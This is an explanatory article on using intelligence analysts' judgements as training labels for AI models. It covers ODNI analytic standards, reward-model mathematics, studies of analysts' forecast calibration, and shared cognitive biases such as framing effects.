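# Training AI on the judgements of intelligence analysts: how reliable the feedback is and how to combine it

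## What does an analyst's feedback teach a model?

Intelligence analysts are officials who turn secret and public information into written judgements for decision-makers. *AI and Expertise*, an essay a counterintelligence analyst wrote for the CIA under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or watch its missile crews, so intelligence officers collect reports, photographs and intercepts, and analysts work out what they mean. This material is plentiful and often contradictory, which is the starting point for IARPA's *REASON*, a US research programme for software that comments on analysts' drafts.

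Agencies now want AI models to take on part of this work. One way to adapt a general-purpose model is to have analysts with security clearances correct, grade and rank its answers, then train it on that feedback. A human judgement used to train or test a model is called a label, and the person who gives it is a labeller. A model trained on analysts' labels learns their habits along with their knowledge, and the training does not check either against the facts.

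### What analysts write, and the rules they write by

Analysts' products run from daily reports on a crisis to the National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement on a large question. One of those estimates is the reason the rules exist in their present form. In 2002 an estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes got the matter wrong, and, as McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, recounts, Congress responded in 2004 with a reform law that included a provision on analytic integrity. The rules now stand in Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. In ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) there are nine tradecraft standards. An analytic report should:

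1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements;
3. keep the underlying intelligence apart from the analyst's assumptions and judgements;
4. consider alternative explanations and outcomes;
5. be relevant to its readers and address the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgements differ from earlier ones, or agree with them;
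8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual material where that helps.

Every agency must also run a programme that evaluates its reports against these standards, so the list also serves as a marking scheme. ODNI has a rating scale for these evaluations. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, calls it the most authoritative guidance for evaluating US intelligence reports and notes that the document does not appear to be public. He also asks whether the method is reliable and valid, and whether anyone should compute an overall score from it. The same questions apply to any scheme that might supply training data.

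The second standard comes with a fixed vocabulary. An estimative term is a word such as "likely" that an analyst uses to express a probability, and ODNI ties each term to a range:

| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
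| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how solid the basis for a judgement is. An analyst can think an event is likely and still have low confidence in that judgement, when the evidence points that way but there is little of it. The analyst must state the likelihood and the confidence level in separate sentences.

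A clearance lets a person see information up to a certain level of secrecy, but some of the most sensitive material is also restricted to compartments, which are open only to people approved by name. Two analysts with the same clearance and job title can therefore grade the same answer from different evidence.

### How labels train a model

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of general text, which makes it fluent but gives it no particular standard of analysis. They then train it on feedback, usually in stages.

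In the first kind of feedback, supervised examples, an analyst writes a good answer to a question or corrects a bad one. Training then raises the probability the model assigns to each successive word of the analyst's version, so the model learns to imitate it. A correction provides a lot of information because it shows what the answer should have been, but writing one takes an analyst time.

Comparisons are cheaper. The model produces two answers to the same question and the analyst picks the better. The datasets that the researchers behind *UltraFeedback* (2023) surveyed give an idea of the difference in supply: Anthropic's set on helpfulness held 118,263 ranked pairs from human labellers, while Shepherd, a set of written critiques, held 1,317. (For their own dataset they used GPT-4 as the labeller and had it give both scores and critiques on about 256,000 answers, a reminder that a label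 need not come from a person at all.)

Even so, no group of analysts can read every answer that a model produces in the course of training. So engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the analysts' choices and stand in for them. It reads an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

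P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

In an invented example, an analyst compares two drafts on whether a certain country will reopen a naval base within six months. Draft A calls this likely, cites two reports, and warns that one of the sources has no direct access to the decision. Draft B states flatly that the base will reopen and cites nothing. If the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8. Sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts a 69% chance that the analyst will pick A.

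If the analyst does pick A, the penalty is small, at −ln(0.69), or about 0.37, and training widens the gap between the two scores a little. If the analyst was in a hurry and picked B because it was crisper, the penalty is −ln(0.31), or about 1.17, and training pushes the scores in the other direction more than twice as hard. One hurried choice does little harm. But the reward model is given only the text, so if enough analysts make that choice, it will learn to score flat, unsourced statements higher even on questions that have nothing to do with naval bases.

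Whether the base reopens doesn't affect how the scores are fitted. If 69 out of 100 analysts prefer draft A, a gap of 0.8 between the drafts' scores fits their choices best, even if A turns out to be wrong. The scores also don't measure absolute quality. Adding ten points to both doesn't change the prediction, and two poor drafts can produce as clear a comparison as two good ones.

In the last stage the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its scores rise. Engineers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

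objective = average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Analysts see few, if any, of the answers at this stage, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. A quirk that decided a small share of the analysts' comparisons can therefore become a regular feature of the model's prose.

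Haecker (2024), in *Could AI help US intelligence end decades-long aversion to unclassified data?*, describes how feedback could mislead a model in an intelligence agency. A grader who knows of a better secret source marks down an answer that cites a public one. If this happens often enough, the model learns to disregard unclassified data. Haecker is a former Army intelligence specialist who was then working for a commercial information company, so he has an interest in the matter, and he offers no measurements. His argument still looks right. Each low mark may be fair, but unless the training data include the better report, nothing in them distinguishes "there was a better report on this question" from "public sources are bad".

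In commercial training the labellers are typically crowdworkers, and they often disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives second-hand figures of 76% agreement among OpenAI's labellers, who had been screened for agreeing with one another, and 63% among Anthropic's. Labellers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. Analysts have expertise that crowdworkers lack, but their questions are also much harder, so they may not agree more often.

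### Four kinds of label

An analyst could give a model at least four kinds of label: a probability for an event, a grade for a report, a preference between two drafts, or a rating of a source. These differ greatly in what would make them correct, though people tend to group them all as "expert feedback".

An analyst's probabilities can be checked against events. If the analyst puts the chance that a base reopens by June at 70%, the outcome will be known in June. One such forecast is weak evidence of the analyst's accuracy, because 70% allows for either outcome, but over many forecasts, events given 70% should happen about seven times in ten. This requires questions that name an event and a date precisely enough for someone to check, and it works better with numbers than with words. "Likely" covers everything from 55% to 80%, and a model trained on the word alone can't tell where in that range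 the analyst's estimate fell.

A report's grade is correct if the report has the qualities it was graded as having. Anyone reading the report can see whether the author considered an alternative or mixed estimative terms from different columns of ODNI's table, but a grader needs to have seen the sources to judge whether the author described them fairly. ODNI asks for the most accurate judgement possible on the information available, so a report can fully meet that standard and still prove wrong, or prove right by luck despite careless work. Waiting for the outcome therefore doesn't settle the grade. Individual raters, even trained ones, also agree poorly on the grade. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) had already proposed using the nine standards to judge whole AI systems.

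When an analyst prefers one draft to another, that single choice combines their judgements on all nine standards and anything else they care about. Nobody has fixed how much each standard should count. If one analyst prefers the draft that is candid about its gaps and another prefers the draft with the clear message up front, it is hard to say that either has made a mistake. There is a definite answer only when the two drafts are identical except for a known error in one of them. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. An analyst choosing between two such drafts would plausibly favour the more assured one for the same reason, and the reward model would then learn to give assured drafts higher scores.

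A rating of a source is right if the source's reports prove true about as often as the rating implies. ODNI's list of relevant factors includes the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and possible denial and deception. A long record of accuracy is weaker evidence when deception is possible, because a source under an adversary's control may report truthfully for years so that one false report will be believed. Agencies also tend to keep the facts that would justify the rating, starting with the source's identity, in restricted compartments.

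Of the four kinds of feedback, only the probability can be checked against a clear right answer on a known date, but the standard training method mostly uses preferences.

### What agencies do now, and what they plan

The most direct public account of analysts as labellers is *Building a Specialized GPT*, an article for AFCEA, an association of military communications professionals. Its author, Brandon Stackpole, who manages a US Army programme, describes three stages of training. Engineers first tune a model on unclassified military text, then train it on curated classified data on a network with no internet connection. Finally, cleared analysts "correct it, rank its answers and teach it nuance", which provides the supervised examples and preferences described above. Stackpole adds that the model must retrieve and cite documents before it answers, which would at least give a labeller something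 to check.

It is unclear how reliable Stackpole's account is. He writes in the present tense, as if the work were under way, but he names no system and gives no figures, and his own programme deals with classified connectivity. His second stage also seems to conflict with press reports from March 2026. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces the opening of an MIT Technology Review story in which a defence official describes such training by AI companies as still under discussion. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models had until then used classified data only to answer questions and had not been trained on it. Stackpole and the press could both be right if a government laboratory has been quietly tuning its own model, but it seems more likely that he is describing how the training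 should be done.

According to The Decoder, the Pentagon plans to bring a copy of a company's model together with classified data in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see them only in rare cases and with a clearance. Tests on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, would come first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* cites one expert's concern that a shared model might reveal secrets to users who lack the clearance for them. No public report has shown that the training has begun. The reports also don't identify who would label the model's answers. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) discusses interim ODNI guidance from November 2024 that covers fine-tuning on data subject to intelligence-collection rules. The guidance shows that officials foresaw such fine-tuning,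 but not that any agency has done it.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software over the coming years. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes him saying that these would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". The agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, but by then AI had generated only one of its intelligence reports. A tool that compares drafts with the standards is grading them, and the natural way to check its grades is to compare them with analysts' grades. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit poses the underlying problem as an open research question, asking how to verify that a model's summaries comply.

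Ordinary use of commercial models on secret networks, by contrast, is well established. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies, and that it now wants several suppliers because the lead changes so often. Replacing a model discards its tuning, but well-made labels can be used to train or test the next one. If models keep changing, the analysts' judgements, including their errors, may last longer than any other part of the system.

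Pentagon contracts give a few more hints. A lawsuit brought to light the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which are reported in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). They include "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis and other fields, and they allow the companies to receive benchmark datasets for military uses. A benchmark normally needs an answer key, and for many intelligence questions an expert would have to write it. A later document, published in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), lists testing and refining OpenAI "Mission Models" on national security problems. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this text was a draft. In the version OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026, the government has blacked out the entire passage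 under the same heading. Neither set of documents, as published, identifies who would do the grading.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the quality of cleared analysts' feedback when they grade, rank or correct a language model's answers. The closest is an ODNI-supported evaluation by John Borek and Seth Marcotte, summarised in the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026). They scored the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's rating scale and compared the results with those of human analysts. The models did worst at describing source quality, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgements. They did best on analysis of alternatives, relevance and clear argument.

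Those weak spots indicate what analysts' feedback would most need to teach, and they include places where a grader has to check the evidence behind the text. But Borek and Marcotte were measuring the models. A study of the labels would need to give the same answers to several cleared analysts independently, include questions whose outcomes are already known, and report how often the analysts agreed and how often they were right. An agency may have done this in secret. Until one publishes, the case for or against using analysts as labellers rests on two related bodies of evidence. Studies of analysts' forecasts compare their judgements with real outcomes, but test only the probability label. Other professions have been studied doing the relevant task, grading AI, but their graders do not work with compartmented information or with sources who may be lying to them.

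## How accurate are analysts' forecasts when someone keeps score?

Intelligence organisations seldom track whether their forecasts come true. One exception is a division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments of foreign developments for senior officials. Between March 2005 and December 2011, its analysts on the Middle East and Africa assigned numerical probabilities to most of the forecasts in their internal drafts. They left these numbers out of the finished reports, but *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared the probabilities in the drafts with what happened. The study is still the best public evidence on how accurate working analysts' probabilities are.

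### The Canadian forecasts

Fifteen analysts wrote the forecasts. Most had postgraduate degrees, and some had long experience in the region. They expressed probabilities on a nine-point scale from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

A manager reviewed each forecast before release, and analysts normally consulted other experts and officials at length while drafting. Mandel and Barnes therefore regard the forecasts as products of the organisation more than of any one person. Two experts from outside the division determined the outcomes. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90%. Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 forecasts to score after excluding those with no number or no clear outcome, and a few others.

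If a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes" and anything else as a "no", the analysts were right 94% of the time. That measure treats 60% and 100% as the same answer, though, so forecasting researchers usually prefer the Brier score. It takes the gap between each probability f and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages over all N forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

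A 75% forecast scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074.

A low score can come from skill or from a predictable world. To separate the two, Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

B = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

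The variance is the score someone would get by always forecasting the overall rate at which such events happen. Discrimination is how much an analyst improves on that score by telling events that will happen from those that won't. It is large if events the analyst puts at 90% happen far more often than events they put at 10%. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happen.

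A forecaster can have one of these qualities without the other. Suppose 40% of the events forecast for some region happen. A forecaster who answers 40% to every question has perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone tell which events will happen. Another forecaster says 60% before every event that happens and 40% before every event that doesn't. This forecaster has poor calibration, but anyone who notices the pattern can get perfect forecasts by reading 60% as 100% and 40% as 0%. For training a model, discrimination is harder to obtain, because arithmetic can correct poor calibration but can't add knowledge the forecaster didn't have.

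The Canadian analysts scored well on discrimination. Their 0.182, out of a possible 0.240, means that their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The analysts also reached 0.940 on the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. This area is the chance that, given one random event that happened and one that didn't, the analyst assigned the higher probability to the one that happened, with ties counting half.

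Senior analysts scored 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909, which means the seniors ranked such a pair wrongly about 5% of the time and the juniors about 9%. This gives an agency some reason to prefer experienced labellers, but the questions were not assigned at random, and the seniors may have covered different topics.

### Too cautious, and how to correct for it

The little calibration error there was came mainly from underconfidence. Events that analysts thought probable happened more often than forecast, and events they thought improbable happened less often. Their confidence fell short by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

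The median shortfall in the Canadian forecasts was 10.6 points on questions that expert coders rated harder and 4.4 on easier ones. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people are more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. The shortfall was also larger on questions that mattered more to policymakers (7.1 points against 4.4).

Mandel and Barnes explain this through accountability. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers, and both may then have to defend them to sceptical officials. Mistakes on important questions have the worst consequences, so people take most care not to overstate their forecasts on those questions. The analysts usually took a side, since few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, but they understated how sure they were.

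The account fits the pattern, but the study had no comparison group of analysts who weren't held accountable, so it can't separate the fear of being wrong from the benefit of having a manager and colleagues read the draft. The scale may also have contributed, because it had no point between 9 and 10 out of 10. In one published example "almost certain" is scored as 9, although the American standards put it at 95–99%. An analyst who thought an event 97% likely had to choose between a 9, which understated the probability, and a 10, which claimed certainty.

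Whatever the cause, a simple formula removes most of the error:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

In this formula, f is the original forecast, t is the corrected one, and a sets the strength of the correction. When a is greater than 1, the correction moves forecasts away from 50% and closer to 0% or 100%. Mandel and Barnes tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 worked best. For example, a forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power 2.2 gives about 11.2, and odds of 11.2 to 1 are a probability of 11.2/12.2, or about 92%. In the same way, 25% becomes about 8%, and 50% doesn't change. This correction reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

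They also tried moving each corrected forecast to the nearest point on the existing scale, so that an office could use the correction without adopting new numbers. This did almost as well, with a typical gap of 4.6 points. However, it turns every 90% into 100%, so a developer who used these figures as labels would teach a model that open questions are settled.

Mandel and Barnes used the same forecasts to choose the value 2.2 and to measure the improvement, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. They also warn other organisations against making their own forecasts more extreme without studying them first. Such a correction is fitted to the habits of one group under one set of working conditions.

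### Were the questions easy?

A score of 0.074 is suspiciously good. In *Judging political judgment*, a comment published alongside the Canadian study, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) noted that more than half of the forecasts had scored 0 or 0.01. Analysts get those scores only by giving 0 or 10% to things that don't happen and 90% or 100% to things that do. Also, 96% of the forecasts were for events less than a year ahead, whereas the experts in Tetlock's earlier research had often forecast five or more years ahead, anonymously and with little at stake.

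The coders had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers ask what they were being compared with. The coders also made those ratings after the events, when outcomes tend to look more predictable than they were. A question can look easy only because of luck. If two navies provoke each other for six months and neither fires, a forecaster who predicted no clash gets an excellent score, but one who put the chance of a clash at 30% may have understood the situation better.

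Tetlock and Mellers add that the best teams in a US forecasting tournament scored about as well as the Canadians over similar periods. Such scores need to be compared with care because they depend on the scale used. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which analyses the tournament, adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, giving a scale from 0 to 2. On that scale, a 75% forecast that comes true scores 0.125, and the Canadian average would be 0.148.

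The decomposition doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares analysts' discrimination with that of someone who knows only the overall frequency of events. The Canadian set included both statements that something would happen and statements that something would not. Someone with no special knowledge could separate many events from non-events by giving a low chance to "these countries will go to war by summer" and a high chance to "this president will still be in office".

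Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this suspicion in a larger follow-up of 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. This time they scored 2,013 forecasts that used verbal terms such as "likely", which they translated into numbers. The forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. Key judgements, the authoritative conclusions of a report, were as accurate as the rest. If easy questions were producing the good results, the forecasts made with near certainty (at 5% or below, or at 95% or above) should have separated events from non-events best, but they did so less well than the more uncertain ones. When Mandel and Barnes assigned 50% to all 1,609 forecasts that were too vague to code, the whole set still did far better than several guessing strategies.

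This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it fully. Key judgements are more important than other forecasts but need not be harder, and an analyst's certainty is a poor measure of how easy a question was. The direct test would be to compare the analysts' forecasts with those of well-read outsiders, or with a rule such as "nothing much changes", on the same questions. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Mandel was sceptical both of people who would claim a clear victory for the intelligence community and of people who would explain the result away, and that still seems the right attitude.

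*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about a decade of this Canadian work and adds a comparison of forecasts made with and without numbers. Accuracy and underconfidence were similar in both groups, as long as the analysts' words were translated into probabilities consistently. Much of the accuracy disappeared when readers relied on their own interpretation of the words, which is evidence for asking labellers for numbers.

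### American reports against a prediction market

Analysts elsewhere have not always scored so well. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested the forecasts in 41 US intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014. The reports were prestigious, and each gave the consensus of specialists from several agencies. The study compared their forecasts with those of a prediction market on a classified network, where thousands of intelligence personnel could buy and sell shares in the answers to questions, using points instead of money. The price of a share serves as the group's probability for the event.

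The reports contained almost no numerical probabilities, so Stastny and Lehner had to infer them. They wrote 99 questions based on statements in the reports and recruited five experienced analysts as readers. Each reader first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and gave the probability that its text implied, setting aside personal opinion. The reader then adjusted that probability for events since publication and gave an updated personal forecast. Because few people had access to the reports, only one to four readers answered each question.

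The probabilities inferred from the reports were off by 0.416 on average, and the market prices by 0.302. The market's access to later news doesn't seem to explain the gap. The market's advantage was largest for questions posted soon after a report came out and almost vanished for those posted more than 50 days later, whereas fresher news should have made it grow over time. Allowing for recent events reduced the average error of the inferred probabilities only to 0.394.

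Both sets of forecasts were badly calibrated:

| Forecast probability (middle of range) | Events that happened, by probability inferred from reports | Events that happened, by market price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 3% |
| 30% | 3% | 11% |
| 50% | 9% | 30% |
| 70% | 33% | 27% |
| 90% | 60% | 100% |

The events nearly always happened less often than forecast, except at the extremes, where some rows contain few questions (the reports' 90% row has only five). The calibration error was 0.097 for the reports, 0.047 for the market and 0.016 for the Canadians.

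The same figures imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who knew nothing about the countries but gave every event an 18% chance would have had an average error of about 0.30, as good as the market's, though nobody knew the 18% in advance. The Canadian forecasts beat this kind of baseline by a wide margin, but neither the American reports nor the market appears to have beaten it. The questions were probably part of the reason. Many came from warnings that a group might do something or that violence could spread, and most such things don't happen by a given date. Stastny and Lehner also thought their questions were unusually hard.

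Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the study had not really measured the reports at all. Each reader gave a personal forecast just before inferring one from the text, on the same scale, and he doubted that anyone could put the first number out of mind. Across 258 pairs the two numbers had a correlation of 0.52. He also calculated Brier scores that the original article had left out:

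| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Probability the reader inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred probability, adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Reader's own forecast, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers' own individual forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. Their accuracy fell when they had to state what a report implied. Mandel reasoned that the test was weak evidence about the reports if its results depended on which readers Stastny and Lehner happened to recruit. He would prefer a trial that gave the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way.

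The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Both numbers concern the same event, so there would be some correlation even if readers copied a report's meaning faithfully. Stastny and Lehner had already compared readers more carefully and found that 61% of the inferred probabilities leaned the same way as the reader's own opinion and 39% the other way, which is a real but not overwhelming bias. Mandel's criticism that the task was vague is better supported. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' inferences differed by 50 percentage points or more. When readers disagree that much about what a report means, its accuracy isn't well defined.

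This dispute over method also matters to anyone collecting labels. Developers with a large archive of reports but few numerical forecasts will be tempted to have people, or a model, infer probabilities from the prose. The labels would then mix the author's judgement with the reader's guess about what the author meant, and nobody could separate the two afterwards.

The five readers come closer than anyone else in the Canadian study to an analyst labelling alone. Before they read the reports, their personal Brier scores averaged 0.194, which shows some skill, since answering 50% every time would score 0.25. But individual scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the worst reader would have done better by always answering 50%. The readers answered different questions, so part of this spread may be luck. Readers who moved their own forecast towards the report's apparent conclusion did not become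 more accurate overall. In 37 cases a reader moved in the opposite direction, and in 32 of these the new forecast was better. The number of cases is small, but they suggest that a report's evidence and reasoning can be more useful than its conclusion.

### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

According to a well-known claim, skilled amateurs with only public information beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. This claim casts doubt on using analysts as a source of probabilities. The amateurs belonged to the Good Judgment Project, the university team that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The project called its top performers superforecasters. *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), from Good Judgment, the company that continued the project's work, puts their advantage at over 30%. The Washington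 Times (2014) had earlier given the same figure for the top one percent of forecasters.

The figure seems to go back to a Washington Post column of 1 November 2013, in which David Ignatius cited a participant in the project. People usually support it with data from an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. They compared the project's forecasts on 139 questions with those of the intelligence community's prediction market, the one Stastny and Lehner used. Fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when the column appeared, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, point out. Ignatius must have relied on earlier data or on a very partial result, and nobody has published which.

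Goldstein's study did find a large gap. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) gives scores of 0.23 for the analysts' market and 0.15 for the project's best method, on a version of the Brier score averaged over the days a question was open. This is the 34.7% improvement that Good Judgment cites. But the winning forecasts came from a pool of thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, and Good Judgment's staff confirm that they have no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

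The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project's method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1, much as the Canadian correction does. The analysts' forecasts were combined only through a prediction market, which apparently had little trading. The researchers also picked the project's method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (IFP, 2023), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, reports that a fair comparison leaves the amateurs about 10% ahead, which was not a statistically significant difference. Tetlock, who co-led the project, had described the result more precisely than the headlines did. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes him saying that the project outperformed a prediction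 market of professional analysts by 25 or 30 percent, which was also about the margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own public market.

Most of the famous 30% probably comes from how people pooled the forecasts, which a later section covers, rather than from who made them. But if secret information gave analysts a large advantage on these questions, their market should have beaten a public one easily, and it didn't. This result may understate how much secrets help, because a public tournament can only use questions that an agency is willing to ask in public, and secrets may help least on those. Christian Ruhl, in a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues, adds that analysts chose which questions to answer, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The evidence shows that a clearance alone is a poor reason to trust someone's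 probabilities, but not that amateurs know more than specialists about the specialists' own subjects.

### Probability labels

A model trained on forecasts like the Canadian ones would learn the analysts' underconfidence. The usual training methods penalise a model for departing from its labels, so if analysts put a certain kind of event at 75%, the model learns to answer 75%, even if such events happen 92% of the time. More labels of the same kind would only bring it closer to 75%. In prose, it would learn to write "likely" where the American standards call for "very likely". Since the Canadian analysts were most cautious on hard and important questions, the model would hedge most where policymakers most need a clear answer.

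That fault is mild and correctable if the labels resemble the Canadian forecasts, but they may not. A manager and often several colleagues reviewed those forecasts, and the analysts expected to be held accountable for them. A labeller may give dozens of probabilities in an afternoon, working alone, for a training set that no policymaker will read.

The closest evidence on bulk labelling instead shows overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) draws on surveys of 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was true. Most of the statements were about current facts. Those given a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. Most of the officials weren't intelligence analysts, and they presumably put less effort into a survey than into their work, but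 the task is more like bulk labelling than drafting a Canadian assessment is.

Overconfidence of this size worsens the Brier score more than the Canadian forecasts' underconfidence does. Calibration error adds the square of the gap to the score, so saying 75% for statements that are true 92% of the time adds about 0.03, while saying 90% for statements that are true 57% of the time adds about 0.11. The Canadian correction would make the officials' answers worse, since it turns 90% into 99%. Correcting their answers would take a value of *a* well below 1. Even that would not fit well, because the formula treats the two ends of the scale alike, but the officials erred more on statements they believed than on statements they doubted (those they put at 10% were true 32% of the time).

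A developer therefore can't tell from an analyst's job title whether to adjust their probabilities, or in which direction. The practical course is to mix questions whose answers are known, or soon will be, into the labelling work, with the same time pressure and amount of review, and to fit the correction to those. The Canadian study had more than 1,500 outcomes for this purpose. With only a few dozen per labeller, a correction for the whole group would be safer than one for each person, because a few lucky or unlucky forecasts can look like a consistent bias.

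## Which biases do analysts share, and does training remove them?

A developer can use known outcomes to correct a group's probabilities, but preferences and grades rarely come with a known answer. Averaging those labels helps when one labeller is too harsh and another too lenient, but it doesn't remove an error that many labellers share, however many of them an agency recruits. Psychologists have looked for shared errors in intelligence staff and have tested two remedies, a method for weighing hypotheses and training in how confident to be.

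### One choice in two wordings

Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell University, persuaded a US intelligence agency to let her team test its staff. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), the team gave agents, students and older graduates 30 problems about risky choices. In the best-known problem of this type, people expect a disease to kill 600, and the participant chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble:

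| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do |

Both certain options leave 200 people alive and 400 dead. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, because 1/3 × 600 = 200. Someone can reasonably like or dislike gambling, but a consistent person makes the same choice in both rows. Most people instead take the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and gamble when they are described as deaths, which psychologists call a framing effect.

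The agents showed a larger framing effect than the students and were more confident in their choices. The graduates were generally about as biased as the students and less biased than the agents. *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that the study included 36 intelligence staff, 63 students and 54 graduates. Of the intelligence staff, 77% were special agents, 7% were officers and 16% were administrators. They had spent an average of seven years at the agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Spooky Judgments*. None of those job titles clearly means "analyst", and with only 36 intelligence staff, the size of the gap between them and the students is uncertain.

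Reyna explains the result with fuzzy-trace theory. People take in both the exact figures and a simple meaning, or gist, and prefer to decide by the gist. When the problem mentions lives saved, the gist is a choice between saving some people and possibly saving nobody, which favours certainty. When it mentions deaths, the choice is between some people dying and possibly nobody dying, which favours the gamble. Experts rely on gist more than novices do, so the theory predicts a larger effect in experts. When the team altered the problems in a way derived from the theory, the students showed as much bias as the agents.

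A much larger study supports only part of this. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 certified public accountants, with an average of 11 years' experience, and 648 students. The accountants showed framing effects similar to the students', and the effect was no smaller on a business problem than on a disease problem. Experience and skill with numbers therefore didn't protect the accountants. It is safer to conclude that experts aren't immune to framing effects than that they are especially prone to them.

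Some researchers, including David Mandel of the Canadian forecasting study, doubt that the two wordings mean the same thing in ordinary speech. For instance, "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. Reyna and colleagues told their participants that every number was exact and still found the effect. They add that people who read the two versions as equivalent also show the effect.

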